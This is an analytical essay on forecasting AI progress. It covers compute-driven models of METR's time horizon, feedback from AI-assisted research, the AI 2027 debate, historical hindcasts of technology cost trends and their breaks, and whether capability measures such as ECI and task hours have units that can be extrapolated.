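Whitfill and colleagues put the chain into equations. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves through experiments, which also need compute, and each further improvement is harder to find than the last. When compute grows at a steady rate, efficiency settles into steady growth at a proportional rate, and so does the horizon:

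growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of compute

Both rates are logarithmic, so a quantity that doubles every year grows at half the rate of one that quadruples every year. In OpenAI's data from 2018 to 2025, the two rates were nearly equal, so c is about 1.

Suppose an AI system has a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, and the horizon doubles every 131 days while compute grows 4.5-fold a year. If the exponential growth rate of compute halves after twelve months, to 2.1-fold a year, the doubling time rises to 262 days, whatever the value of c.

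| Target | Months to reach it if compute growth holds | Months if it halves after a year |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 16 | 21 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 32 | 52 |

The nearer target slips by about four months and the further one by twenty, because more of the growth needed to reach the further one comes after the slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues ran the same calculation with OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget, in which growth slows around 2028. The slowdown delayed the projected date of a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033 at 50% reliability, and by seven years at 80%. When they assumed diminishing returns to compute, which the bend in their data weakly suggests, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven. They started from the older trend, with a doubling time of seven months, so their dates are probably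 too late, but a slowdown would still delay distant targets more than near ones.

The equation holds only if c stays constant, and recent data cast doubt on this. METR's doubling time is less than half as long when the fit starts in 2024 instead of 2019. Public data are too scarce to show whether compute growth sped up by a similar factor. If it didn't, something else has been raising the horizon.

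If compute stopped growing entirely, the forecast would depend on a disputed assumption about algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues' equations assume that this progress needs ever more experiments, so growth in the time horizon would fade towards zero. If algorithms instead kept improving threefold a year on the same computers, then with their slope of 0.454 the horizon would still grow 1.65-fold a year, doubling about every 17 months. They chose the stricter assumption partly for simplicity, and they say it rules out by construction any runaway growth from software alone. When they added human researchers as a second input, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

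### What could slow the inputs?

The supply of chips already limits how fast training compute can grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, more slowly than training compute has grown. Training compute can grow faster than the stock of chips only if training runs use a larger share of it or last longer, and neither can continue indefinitely. If growth in training compute slowed from 4.5-fold a year to 3.3-fold, a doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to about 165.

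Money is a more distant limit. The revenue of AI companies has been growing about threefold a year, but most of their spending is paid for by investors who expect later returns, and those expectations can change faster than revenue. Eventually the size of the economy would limit spending. Power and building sites are more local limits. The Economist counted at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

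People disagree about the role of data in AI progress. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what passes for algorithmic progress is really better data. Filtering out bad text probably improves data only once, but companies may be able to keep producing new practice tasks for reinforcement learning, perhaps with AI systems doing much of the work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, predicted that limits on compute would slow the horizon's growth somewhat and that extra investment in algorithms would partly offset the slowdown.

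People can also decide to stop the inputs. OpenAI paused training of its latest AI systems in August 2026 and again in September. A short pause like this moves the trend line to the right without changing its slope. At 131 days per doubling, a month without progress sets the trend back by less than a quarter of a doubling, which would be hard to notice among the noisy points on METR's chart. The loss is even smaller if new chips keep arriving during the pause, or if competitors carry on and only one company's place in the ranking is affected. A lasting legal limit on the size of training runs would be a regime change. A forecaster can't predict either kind of decision from the growth of chip production, and has to estimate its chance from politics and from how companies respond to accidents.

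### If AI speeds up AI research

The inputs so far have all come from outside the AI systems themselves. But AI systems now write code and run experiments for the companies that build them, so capability is becoming an input to its own growth. METR predicted in a 2025 paper that AI research would be substantially automated once time horizons reached tens of hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026.

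Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough to keep accelerating progress even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires that

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They set the first to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been growing roughly threefold a year. The third is 6.5, based on the relation between compute and the ECI. For the product to exceed 1, the middle factor must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point has to make research about 15% more productive.

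Cunningham and colleagues had only a rough guide to the actual figure. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude had gained 16 ECI points since early 2025, when it had almost no effect on productivity. Spread evenly, that is 9% per point. Since such self-reports are probably too high, they conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining. Below the threshold, feedback still speeds up progress, but the acceleration would fade without more people and chips.

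That verdict could easily change. A newer estimate by Anson Ho puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% already reached. The flatter relation between compute and capability that Whitfill and colleagues found would raise the threshold to about 30%. The figure of 9% per point is also doubtful, because it spreads the fourfold gain evenly over 16 points. If the whole gain came with the last 8, each of those points was worth 19%. Cunningham and colleagues themselves think the return is rising.

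Bottlenecks could also cut an acceleration short. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they made that process free, the total cost would fall by only half, and further progress would again depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

Economists often model the feedback from AI systems helping to build better ones as dA/dt = kA^r, where A is capability. If r is greater than 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that this result depends on treating the feedback as instantaneous. In reality, each step from one AI system to the better one it helps to build takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time. Capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough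 that infinitely many steps take a finite total time. Otherwise, growth can be faster than exponential, but capability never reaches infinity, however large the gain from each step.

In the earlier curve, the first doubling of the time horizon takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The 30th doubling would take only about six days. Companies would then have to build a new generation of AI systems every few days, or get many doublings out of each generation. Ord thinks it more plausible that the generation time falls to some minimum. Growth would then speed up for a while, settle into a faster exponential and finally level off. A forecaster who fitted a superexponential curve during the first phase would get the second phase badly wrong.

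### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast to include this feedback. In the scenario, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. One method behind the forecast extended METR's 80% time horizon until AI systems could replace human coders. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to a curve in which the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

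The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, pointed out that this curve reaches infinity after 45 months whatever the starting horizon. When a reader changed that horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave a median date of 2035 for superhuman coders. The forecasters had treated the 10% as certain, and titotal found their reasons weak. For example, the forecasters argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Titotal doubted this, since AI systems have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. The forecasters also cited the recent speed-up in METR's data, but a single switch to a faster exponential would explain it just as well.

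Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied that they would drop one of their arguments, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that their choice of superexponential curve was fairly arbitrary and that more empirical support would be good, but they didn't think they could get that support yet without leaving out highly relevant factors. They thought their forecast was the least bad one available, and that publishing its assumptions let critics like titotal find its faults.

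That is a good defence of making the calculation, and a plain exponential contains hidden guesses of its own, but neither point shows how much to trust the answer. The group's next version, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the median date for full automation of coding three to five years later, and attributes the change more to better modelling of AI's effect on research than to new data. Lifland then used his judgement to adjust the result for unknown errors and possible shortages of data, which gave a final 80% range of 2027 to 2085. It is sensible for the calculation to include inputs that may slow, research that AI may speed up, and time horizons that may get easier to extend. But this causal detail has not made the forecast more precise, because revising guessed values can still move the date by several years.

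### Tasks that AI systems cannot do yet

Even a perfect account of the time horizon would cover only the kinds of task METR tests. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that extrapolation works for tasks AI systems already do with some competence and fails for tasks they can't do at all. Scores on tasks they can't do stay near zero for years, so extrapolating from them puts success decades or centuries away. Erdil's example is a 2016 table of what AI could do, by the computer scientist Andrew Ng. The table omitted programming, mathematics and question answering, all of which became central within a decade.

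For such tasks, Erdil would start from the human brain, which proves that they are possible with a certain amount of compute and data. He argues that developers already have enough of both for most tasks and lack only an algorithm as good as the brain's. He assumes that finding one will take a total amount of compute between what developers have used so far (10^26 to 10^30 operations) and the most that evolution could have used (10^45). He treats every order of magnitude in that range as equally likely. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of those 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives a chance of nearly 20% that developers find the algorithm by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the reasoning, but adds that the true figure should be well above 10% because developers have shortcuts that evolution lacked.

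His criticism of extrapolation is more convincing than his replacement for it. If the search needed at most 10^35 operations, the same method would give between 33% and 60% before any discount, and his argument doesn't establish which upper limit is right. But the distinction is useful for interpreting METR's trend. The trend supports forecasts about longer software tasks that a computer can score, but it gives little guidance about work where success is hard to check. For that work, the availability of data and a usable reward signal is probably a better guide than any fitted line.

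### Which inputs can a forecaster check?

A causal forecast replaces the question of whether the trend will last with questions about its inputs, some of which can be answered before the forecast date. Data centres take a long time to build, so much of next year's compute is already visible in construction sites, chip orders and company budgets. Algorithms and feedback are harder to assess. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI systems for their own research. They ask companies to publish that figure, along with the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the share of technical advances that AI systems produce. Ord also wants companies to report their generation times.

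The duration rule gives a rough estimate of how much such checking should raise confidence. It gave three independent inputs, each growing for seven years, a 47% chance of all continuing for two more. If a forecaster inspects the construction plans and raises the estimate for compute from 78% to 95%, the chance that all three continue rises to 57%. To go much higher, the forecaster would need equally solid evidence about algorithms and data, but companies keep most of that private.

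## How often have technology trends held, and why did some break?

A forecaster without inside information from AI companies can still check how well trend extrapolation has worked for other technologies. Researchers have cost records for dozens of products, some covering several decades. They can use these records to run a hindcast, which means extending a trend using only the data available at some past date and comparing the result with what happened.

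### Fifty-three technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) made 6,391 hindcasts of the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, polyester fibre and Japanese beer. Each hindcast used only the latest six years of costs, which give five yearly changes, and covered up to 20 years ahead.

They treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

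y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change (the drift), and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. For solar modules, μ is −0.10 and K is 0.15. The price falls by about 10% in a typical year, but if the shocks follow a bell curve, it rises in about one year out of four.

The usual alternative is a fixed line plus noise, y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t). Suppose a shortage of silicon makes solar modules 20% more expensive than the trend implies. A forecaster using a fixed line expects the price to return to the line the following year. In a random walk, the shock is permanent, so every later price is 20% higher than it would have been. Because these shocks accumulate, even a forecaster who knew μ exactly would make larger errors at longer horizons.

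The fixed-line version also starts its forecast from the trend line, while the random walk starts from the latest measurement. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecasts better on average, especially over short periods. For AI the choice is less clear. Any single time horizon measurement is noisy, which favors starting from the line, but later systems can still use a better training method once it has been found, which favors starting from the latest measurement.

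### How fast the error grows

The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the past m yearly changes, written μ̂, and adds τμ̂ to the latest value to forecast τ years ahead. The error is then

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next τ shocks

Each shock has variance K², so τ independent shocks add up to a variance of τK². The estimate μ̂ is an average of m noisy changes and has variance K²/m. The forecaster multiplies it by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add:

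variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The table gives this variance in units of K².

| Yearly changes in the record (m) | 1 year ahead | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 43.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 30 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 16.3 |

With five past changes, the forecast variance is 2.8K² at two years and 10K² at five years. Half of the five-year variance comes from uncertainty about the slope, and that share grows at longer horizons. For solar modules, a variance of 10K² corresponds to a typical error of a factor of 1.6 in either direction.

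Measuring more often does little to improve the estimate of the drift. The average yearly change is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years between them, because the values in between cancel. A dozen AI systems released over three years therefore give no better an estimate of the drift than the first and last alone. If the trend is a fixed line, however, each additional point narrows the uncertainty about the slope.

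The forecaster also has to estimate K, which multiplies the expected squared error, relative to the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 2 when m is 5. The errors then follow a Student t distribution, in which extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution.

If all this is right, forecast errors from very different technologies can be compared. Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's estimated K and by the square root of τ + τ²/m. After this scaling, errors in forecasting beer one year ahead and transistors ten years ahead should follow the same distribution. The errors grew with the forecast period at about the expected rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as expected, probably because shocks are correlated over time, so fast years tend to follow fast years. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the scaled errors did follow a single distribution.

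The model succeeds partly because Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the runs, 0.63, to match the errors. Estimating it from the individual technologies gave about 0.25, which doesn't fit the errors. They concede that they can't tell whether their growth model is well specified. But the practical correction is modest, since doubling the variance makes a forecast range only 1.4 times as wide.

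Some of the cost records contain obvious structural breaks. Farmer and Lafond didn't model these, so the measured forecast errors already include their effects. They conclude that breaks happen but are neither large nor common enough to prevent forecasting. Longer records also gave better forecasts, which is expected if the drift of most technologies is fairly stable. They tried records of up to 35 yearly changes, though only five technologies had enough data for that. Over the longest forecast periods, costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted.

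### Does this carry over to AI?

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which left 53. A forecaster in 1970 couldn't have excluded nuclear power on those grounds, because most of its cost increases were still to come. The error distribution therefore describes technologies that turned out to keep improving. Farmer and Lafond got much the same result when they repeated the analysis with half of the technologies removed at random, but this test can't reveal a bias in how the original set was put together. People also tend to compile long price records for products that stayed on the market.

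The records are also limited to unit costs. A kilowatt-hour is the same thing in every decade, whereas a time horizon depends on which tasks the testers include. Some evidence suggests that performance behaves similarly to costs. *Technological Parasitism* (Coccia, 2019) quotes a study by Christopher Magee and colleagues of 28 fields that used record performances from many different designs, much like the frontier AI systems in METR's series. Exponential improvement over time described those fields better than a relation with cumulative production did.

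Speed is a bigger obstacle. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample, has a drift of −0.84 a year, and most of the chemicals are between −0.02 and −0.12. An AI time horizon that doubles every 131 days has a drift of 1.93. Farmer and Lafond found that faster technologies are noisier, with K rising almost in proportion to the rate of improvement. Their two fits of this relation imply a K of about 0.8 or 1.5 for AI, but both are extrapolated far beyond the data.

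The earlier forecast was that AI systems would reach a time horizon of one working month 16 months after February 2026. With three yearly changes since 2023, the formula gives that date a standard error of 7 months for the lower K and 13 months for the higher. METR's 95% interval for the slope alone put the date 13 to 20 months away. The AI data can't show whether the borrowed values of K are too pessimistic, because the correction for estimating K divides by m − 3, which is zero with three yearly changes.

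### Time or effort?

Farmer and Lafond's method is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different rule for aircraft, in which cost falls by a fixed proportion each time cumulative production doubles. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both rules and four others in hindcasts on 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast badly, as is typical of overfitting, so Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

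The differences between technologies were about ten times larger than the differences between the rules, so knowing how erratic a technology is helps a forecaster more than picking the best rule. But none of the six rules was a hyperbolic curve or an S-curve in time, so the comparison doesn't show whether the choice between those and an exponential matters.

Moore's and Wright's laws predict costs equally well because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate g and cost is proportional to cumulative production to the power −w, cost falls at the steady rate wg, so the two laws give the same forecast. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, derived the error variance for Wright's law and found that it equals that for Moore's law when production grows steadily. The data can distinguish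 the laws only where production growth fluctuates, which it mostly didn't in the 51 technologies they studied.

AI forecasters have the same problem with compute. Compute has grown steadily over time, so a forecast based on compute fits the past as well as one based on the date. The two forecasts will diverge only if the growth of compute changes. Nagy and colleagues' cost data are little help in choosing between them, because few of the technologies they cover had a large fall in production.

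### Trends compared with experts

Most technology forecasts rely on human judgment rather than formulas. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) studied nine attributes of past forecasts and found that only the method and the length of the forecast period significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

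*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the predicted waiting time, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years. By that standard, about 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, and only 14% of longer ones did.

Kott and Perconti report much better results for 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. But they tested whether a technology would exist within 25 years, which is easier to predict than the year it will arrive. They counted a prediction as true if the technology existed anywhere in the developed world by 2020, even in experimental use, and they removed the original caveats about what would have to happen first.

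Forecasts about computing have done relatively well. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had expected in 1967 to arrive by the end of the century. Fewer than half arrived in time, but about 80% of those in computers and communication did. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but couldn't explain why.

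*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to directly testing experts against trend formulas. It used Moore's and Wright's laws to forecast the costs of six energy technologies from various past dates, and compared the results with experts' predictions. The formulas came closer to the actual costs in 2019, and their ranges contained those costs more often. This fits a wider pattern of overconfidence, in which actual values too often fall outside the ranges that experts give (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021, *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*).

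Every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. If so, the underestimates had a common cause, and together they provide little more evidence than a single underestimate would. Averaging over many technologies doesn't protect a forecaster from a shock that affects all of them, and AI trends are at least as closely linked, since most of them depend on the same few companies and the same chips.

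### How common are breaks?

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020). It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It found that 20 of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 had a jump of more than 100 years that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons caused a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive.

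These shares overstate the base rate, because AI Impacts chose trends that it thought might contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post with a separate list of 50 technologies, finds a "big" discontinuity in 12 of them, or 24%.

For trend extrapolation, a change of slope matters more than a jump because the slope determines every later forecast. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) counted relatively sharp changes in growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of them, at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, a new ceramic raised the highest known temperature for superconductivity by an amount that would have taken 140 years at the earlier pace. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4. Grace calls the association a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should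 suspect that the slope has changed too.

These counts can't be turned into a hazard rate for AI. The trends span anywhere from a few years to several millennia, and a ten-year threshold means little for a series as young as METR's. At one doubling every 131 days, a ten-year discontinuity would be 28 doublings at once, a 250-million-fold jump in the time horizon. A far smaller break could invalidate every forecast made from an AI trend. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition up to 2012, had no discontinuity of ten years or more.

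Whether a trend counts as broken also depends on the curve the forecaster expected. The size of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows up to eleven discontinuities between 1637 and 1876 if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none if one expects hyperbolic growth. The hyperbola fitted very well and implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s. Grace's impression is that little happened for some time afterwards. The civilian steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, apparently remained the largest ship ever built for about forty years.

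### Two trends that stopped

Intel's first 486 processor, sold in 1989, had a clock speed of 25 megahertz. By November 2004, its Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, 152 times as fast, so clock speed had doubled about every 26 months for 15 years. Intel's fastest desktop chip in March 2024 peaked at 6.2 gigahertz, compared with the roughly 1,900 gigahertz it would have reached if the earlier trend had continued.

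The trend had depended on a scaling rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. The power a transistor uses is proportional to its capacitance, the square of its voltage and its switching frequency. If engineers shrink all its dimensions and its voltage by a factor k, its capacitance also falls by k and its frequency can rise by k, so its power falls by k². Its area also falls by k², so the chip gets no hotter. But below about one volt, transistors leak too much current when switched off, so in the early 2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step with size. At constant voltage, the same changes in size and frequency multiply the heat per unit of area by k², or about two for each generation of chips. Intel cancelled its planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in October 2004.

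Dennard's paper had already pointed out that the switching-off behaviour of transistors doesn't scale. An engineer could therefore have identified the limit thirty years ahead, though not the year it would take effect. Only the clock-speed trend ended. Chipmakers kept fitting more transistors onto each chip and used them for extra processor cores, so a forecast of transistor counts instead of clock speeds would have stayed accurate for many more years.

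Many long exponential trends are a series of S-curves. *The real cost of sequencing*, a 2016 paper on genetics and computing, describes how each computer hardware technology improves quickly and then levels off, while the overall trend continues because another technology takes over. Such a trend breaks when no new technology replaces one that has leveled off.

The airspeed record rose for decades but has not been broken since 1976. Propeller aircraft reached 469 miles per hour in 1939 and hardly got any faster, because propeller blades lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. Jets took the record to 606 in 1945. In March 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British experimental jet, reached 1,132. AI Impacts counts this as a 19-year discontinuity, meaning that the record jumped by as much as it would have in 19 years at the previous rate of 16 miles per hour a year. The record then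 rose by an average of 53 miles per hour a year until 1976, when the American SR-71 reached 2,193. Another fifty years at that rate would have taken it past 4,800.

Engineers did have a faster technology. The rocket-powered X-15 flew at 4,520 miles per hour in 1967, but it didn't qualify for the record because a bomber had to carry it into the air. Hardly anyone needed a jet that fast. Armed forces had been the main customers for speed, but in 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile. According to Grace, such missiles cut a weapon's travel time between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Satellites later took over much of the photography that had justified very fast spy planes. The record stalled largely because the money went elsewhere, which a curve fitted to speeds could not have shown.

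### A trend that sped up and one that reversed

The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracks what its sequencing centres spend to read a human genome. The cost fell from $61 million in September 2002 to $7.1 million in October 2007, or 35% a year. Extending that trend by four years gives about $1.3 million. The actual cost in October 2011 was $7,743, so the forecast would have been about 165 times too high.

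In January 2008 the centres began to switch from Sanger sequencing, which reads DNA fragments one at a time or in small batches, to machines that read millions of fragments in parallel. The decline in sequencing costs later slowed again, and between October 2011 and October 2013 the cost fell by only a third.

DNA sequencing is one of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, so it is a good test of their claim about breaks. The five yearly changes before October 2007 give a K of about 0.2. Even with the allowance for runs of shocks, the 2011 cost is more than seven standard errors from the forecast. But five changes give such a poor estimate of K that, under the Student distribution, an error that large would still occur about once in 500 forecasts. The method can be well calibrated over thousands of forecasts and still miss by a factor of 165 on a single technology.

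A careful observer had some warning, because companies had been selling the new machines since 2005, more than two years before the break appeared in the institute's figures. Grace makes a similar point about missiles. Rockets were slower or shorter-ranged than aircraft at first but improved faster, so someone who plotted them separately could have predicted when they would take over.

The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States rose by a factor of two or three after the first commercial plant opened in 1956, according to Farmer and Lafond. For several decades, official and industry cost forecasts were too low by about a factor of three. Regulators tightened safety rules while plants were under construction, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so builders had to redo finished work and pay interest for longer. Costs have continued to exceed forecasts. The developers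 of two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia expected to spend about $14 billion and finish by 2017, but the reactors started up in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion.

People dispute how much of this is due to regulation. Costs also rose in France, where one state-owned company built many similar reactors under fairly stable rules, but they fell in South Korea. Another explanation is that a nuclear plant is a huge construction project adapted to its site, so builders get few chances to apply what they learn, whereas a solar factory makes millions of identical panels. This explanation has some support from forecasts. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that derives a technology's rate of cost decline solely from expert ratings of how complex it is and how much customisation it needs. For wind, solar panels and concentrated solar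 power, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs.

### Looking for the same conditions in AI

Clock speeds rose for as long as chipmakers could accept higher power use, which went from a few watts in a 486 to 115 in the last Pentium 4s. Forecasters can check for a similar tradeoff in AI by tracking the cost of running the record-holding system on each task. If the time horizon doubles only because developers spend several times as much on every attempt, the trend can last only as long as spending keeps growing, which its chart doesn't show. Forecasters can estimate running costs from prices and the amount of text a system generates per task, which are mostly public. Prices may understate those costs, though, because companies can sell access at a loss.

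The airspeed record could keep rising only if there was a successor technology and a customer for it. AI companies' revenue gives some evidence about customers. Outsiders can't reliably check whether the companies have another training method ready for when reinforcement learning stops producing gains, and even the companies may not know how much that method will improve their models.

New methods are easier to spot once products that use them are on sale. A forecaster can then plot AI systems trained to reason at length separately from other systems and check whether their trend is steeper. On a chart of only record-setting systems, the difference appears only after the new systems have overtaken the old ones. There are too few systems of each kind to estimate the slopes precisely, but the public knew about o1-preview when it was released in September 2024, long before METR had enough data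 to fit a separate trend from 2024 onwards.

AI software resembles solar panels more than nuclear plants, because a company can copy a trained system at almost no cost. Data centres and power stations are more like nuclear plants, so forecasters who estimate next year's compute from construction plans should allow for delays and rising costs.

The length of the record is the easiest condition to check. When a forecast extends as many years ahead as the record covers, uncertainty about the slope contributes as much to the forecast's variance as all the future shocks combined. For METR's trend since 2023, this happens about three years ahead. If a forecaster starts the trend in 2024 to capture the faster doubling, it happens about two years ahead.

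## Are the measures of AI capability good enough to extrapolate?

AI capability has no natural unit, unlike the cost of electricity. METR and Epoch AI construct their scales from test results, and their choices affect how straight a trend looks, how steep it is, and how far apart two AI systems appear to be.

### The same progress on different scales

Suppose a company releases five AI systems, six months apart, with time horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. The table shows them on four scales.

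| System | Time horizon | Doublings since the first system | Index points, at five per doubling | Square root of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 0 | 130 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 hours | 1 | 135 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 hours | 2 | 140 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 8 hours | 3 | 145 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 16 hours | 4 | 150 | 2 |

All the columns describe the same test results, but the trend depends on the unit. Progress speeds up when measured in hours, with gains of 1, 2, 4 and 8. It is linear when measured in index points or in doublings, which are a logarithmic scale. It slows down in the last column.

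All four scales put the systems in the same order, as any order-preserving rescaling would. Claims that depend only on that order therefore hold on every scale. For example, system 4 is better than system 3, and it is the first to reach the level listed as 8 hours in one column and 145 points in another. How many months one company trails another in reaching that level is also the same on every scale. But the size of a gain depends on the scale, so the table can't show whether progress is accelerating, whether one release was a bigger step than another, or whether system 5 is twice or sixteen times as capable as system 1.

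Comparing gains requires a scale with units of equal size, such as degrees Celsius. Saying "twice as much" also requires a true zero, which the Kelvin scale has and Celsius lacks. In an August 2026 essay, Gregory Lewis argued that no present measure of general AI capability has even equal units. The ECI rises roughly linearly and the time horizon rises roughly exponentially, but he regards the two as essentially the same chart with a transformed vertical axis.

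### Are ECI points equal in size?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Epoch says other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points, but it treats a change in the slope of the trend as faster or slower progress.

Lewis replies that the equal units come from Epoch's assumption that a logistic curve relates benchmark scores to capability. Under that curve, on a benchmark whose slope is 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores about as well but space the AI systems differently. For example, a rise from 88% to 98% is 1.9 units under the logistic curve but only 1.4 under a curve based on the normal distribution, scaled so that the rise from 27% to 50% is still one unit.

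Lewis thinks the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall picture. He worries more about the benchmarks, which people design to tell current AI systems apart. If AI progress slowed while new benchmarks responded to smaller and smaller differences in ability, scores on those benchmarks would keep climbing quickly, and the index might too. Epoch's method can separate this effect from real progress by estimating a slope for each benchmark, but only if every benchmark's scores follow a curve of the same shape. Lewis doubts that they do, and the data are limited. They cover about 50 benchmarks and about 200 AI systems, and most systems were tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

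### Are hours a better unit?

The time horizon has a true zero, and two hours is twice one hour. Lewis accepts this but denies that capability is proportional to the time horizon. METR estimates the horizon at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

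Lewis suggests that the exponential trend in task length comes from how people work. The time a person needs may grow exponentially as a task gets harder, so steady gains in an AI system's ability would appear as repeated doublings of task length. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in how long people take to answer test questions. Lewis also found that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the share of METR's tasks that a system completes, with each doubling adding about six percentage points. At one doubling every 131 days, that is about 17 points a year. The exponential growth in the horizon and the steady rise in the share of tasks completed are then two descriptions of the same results.

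Defenders can reply that time matters in its own right, because employers pay for labour by the hour. A system that can take over tasks twice as long may therefore be able to take over tasks worth twice as much. Lewis concedes that this reading of the horizon is reasonable, but the link to economic value looks loose. While the horizon grew from about one hour to about five, the measured effect of AI on software engineers in METR's studies went from a slowdown of about 20% to a speedup of about 20%, with many caveats.

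Treating the time horizon as a measure of capability itself leads to much larger claims. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI in 2030 will have roughly 5,000 times the capability of GPT-4 and 200 times that of GPT-5. They took METR's 80% time horizons for ten AI systems with "gpt" in their names, divided each by GPT-4's, fitted a straight line to the logarithms, which gave a doubling time of about seven months, and extended the line to the end of 2030.

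A factor of 5,000 is 12.3 doublings. At five ECI points per doubling, the same forecast is a gain of about 61 points, which nobody could express as "times more capable". The factor also depends on METR's choice of tasks. The two projections imply that GPT-5 is 25 times as capable as GPT-4, but the ratio of their 50% horizons in METR's revised suite is 61. O'Neill and colleagues warn that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. Even if it does, they have projected the length of certain tasks, and nothing in the data supports converting that length into a multiple of capability.

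### Can a forecaster avoid the problem?

A forecast that names a fixed threshold avoids much of this trouble. For example, rescaling the measure doesn't affect whether any AI system completes 167-hour tasks half the time by the middle of 2027.

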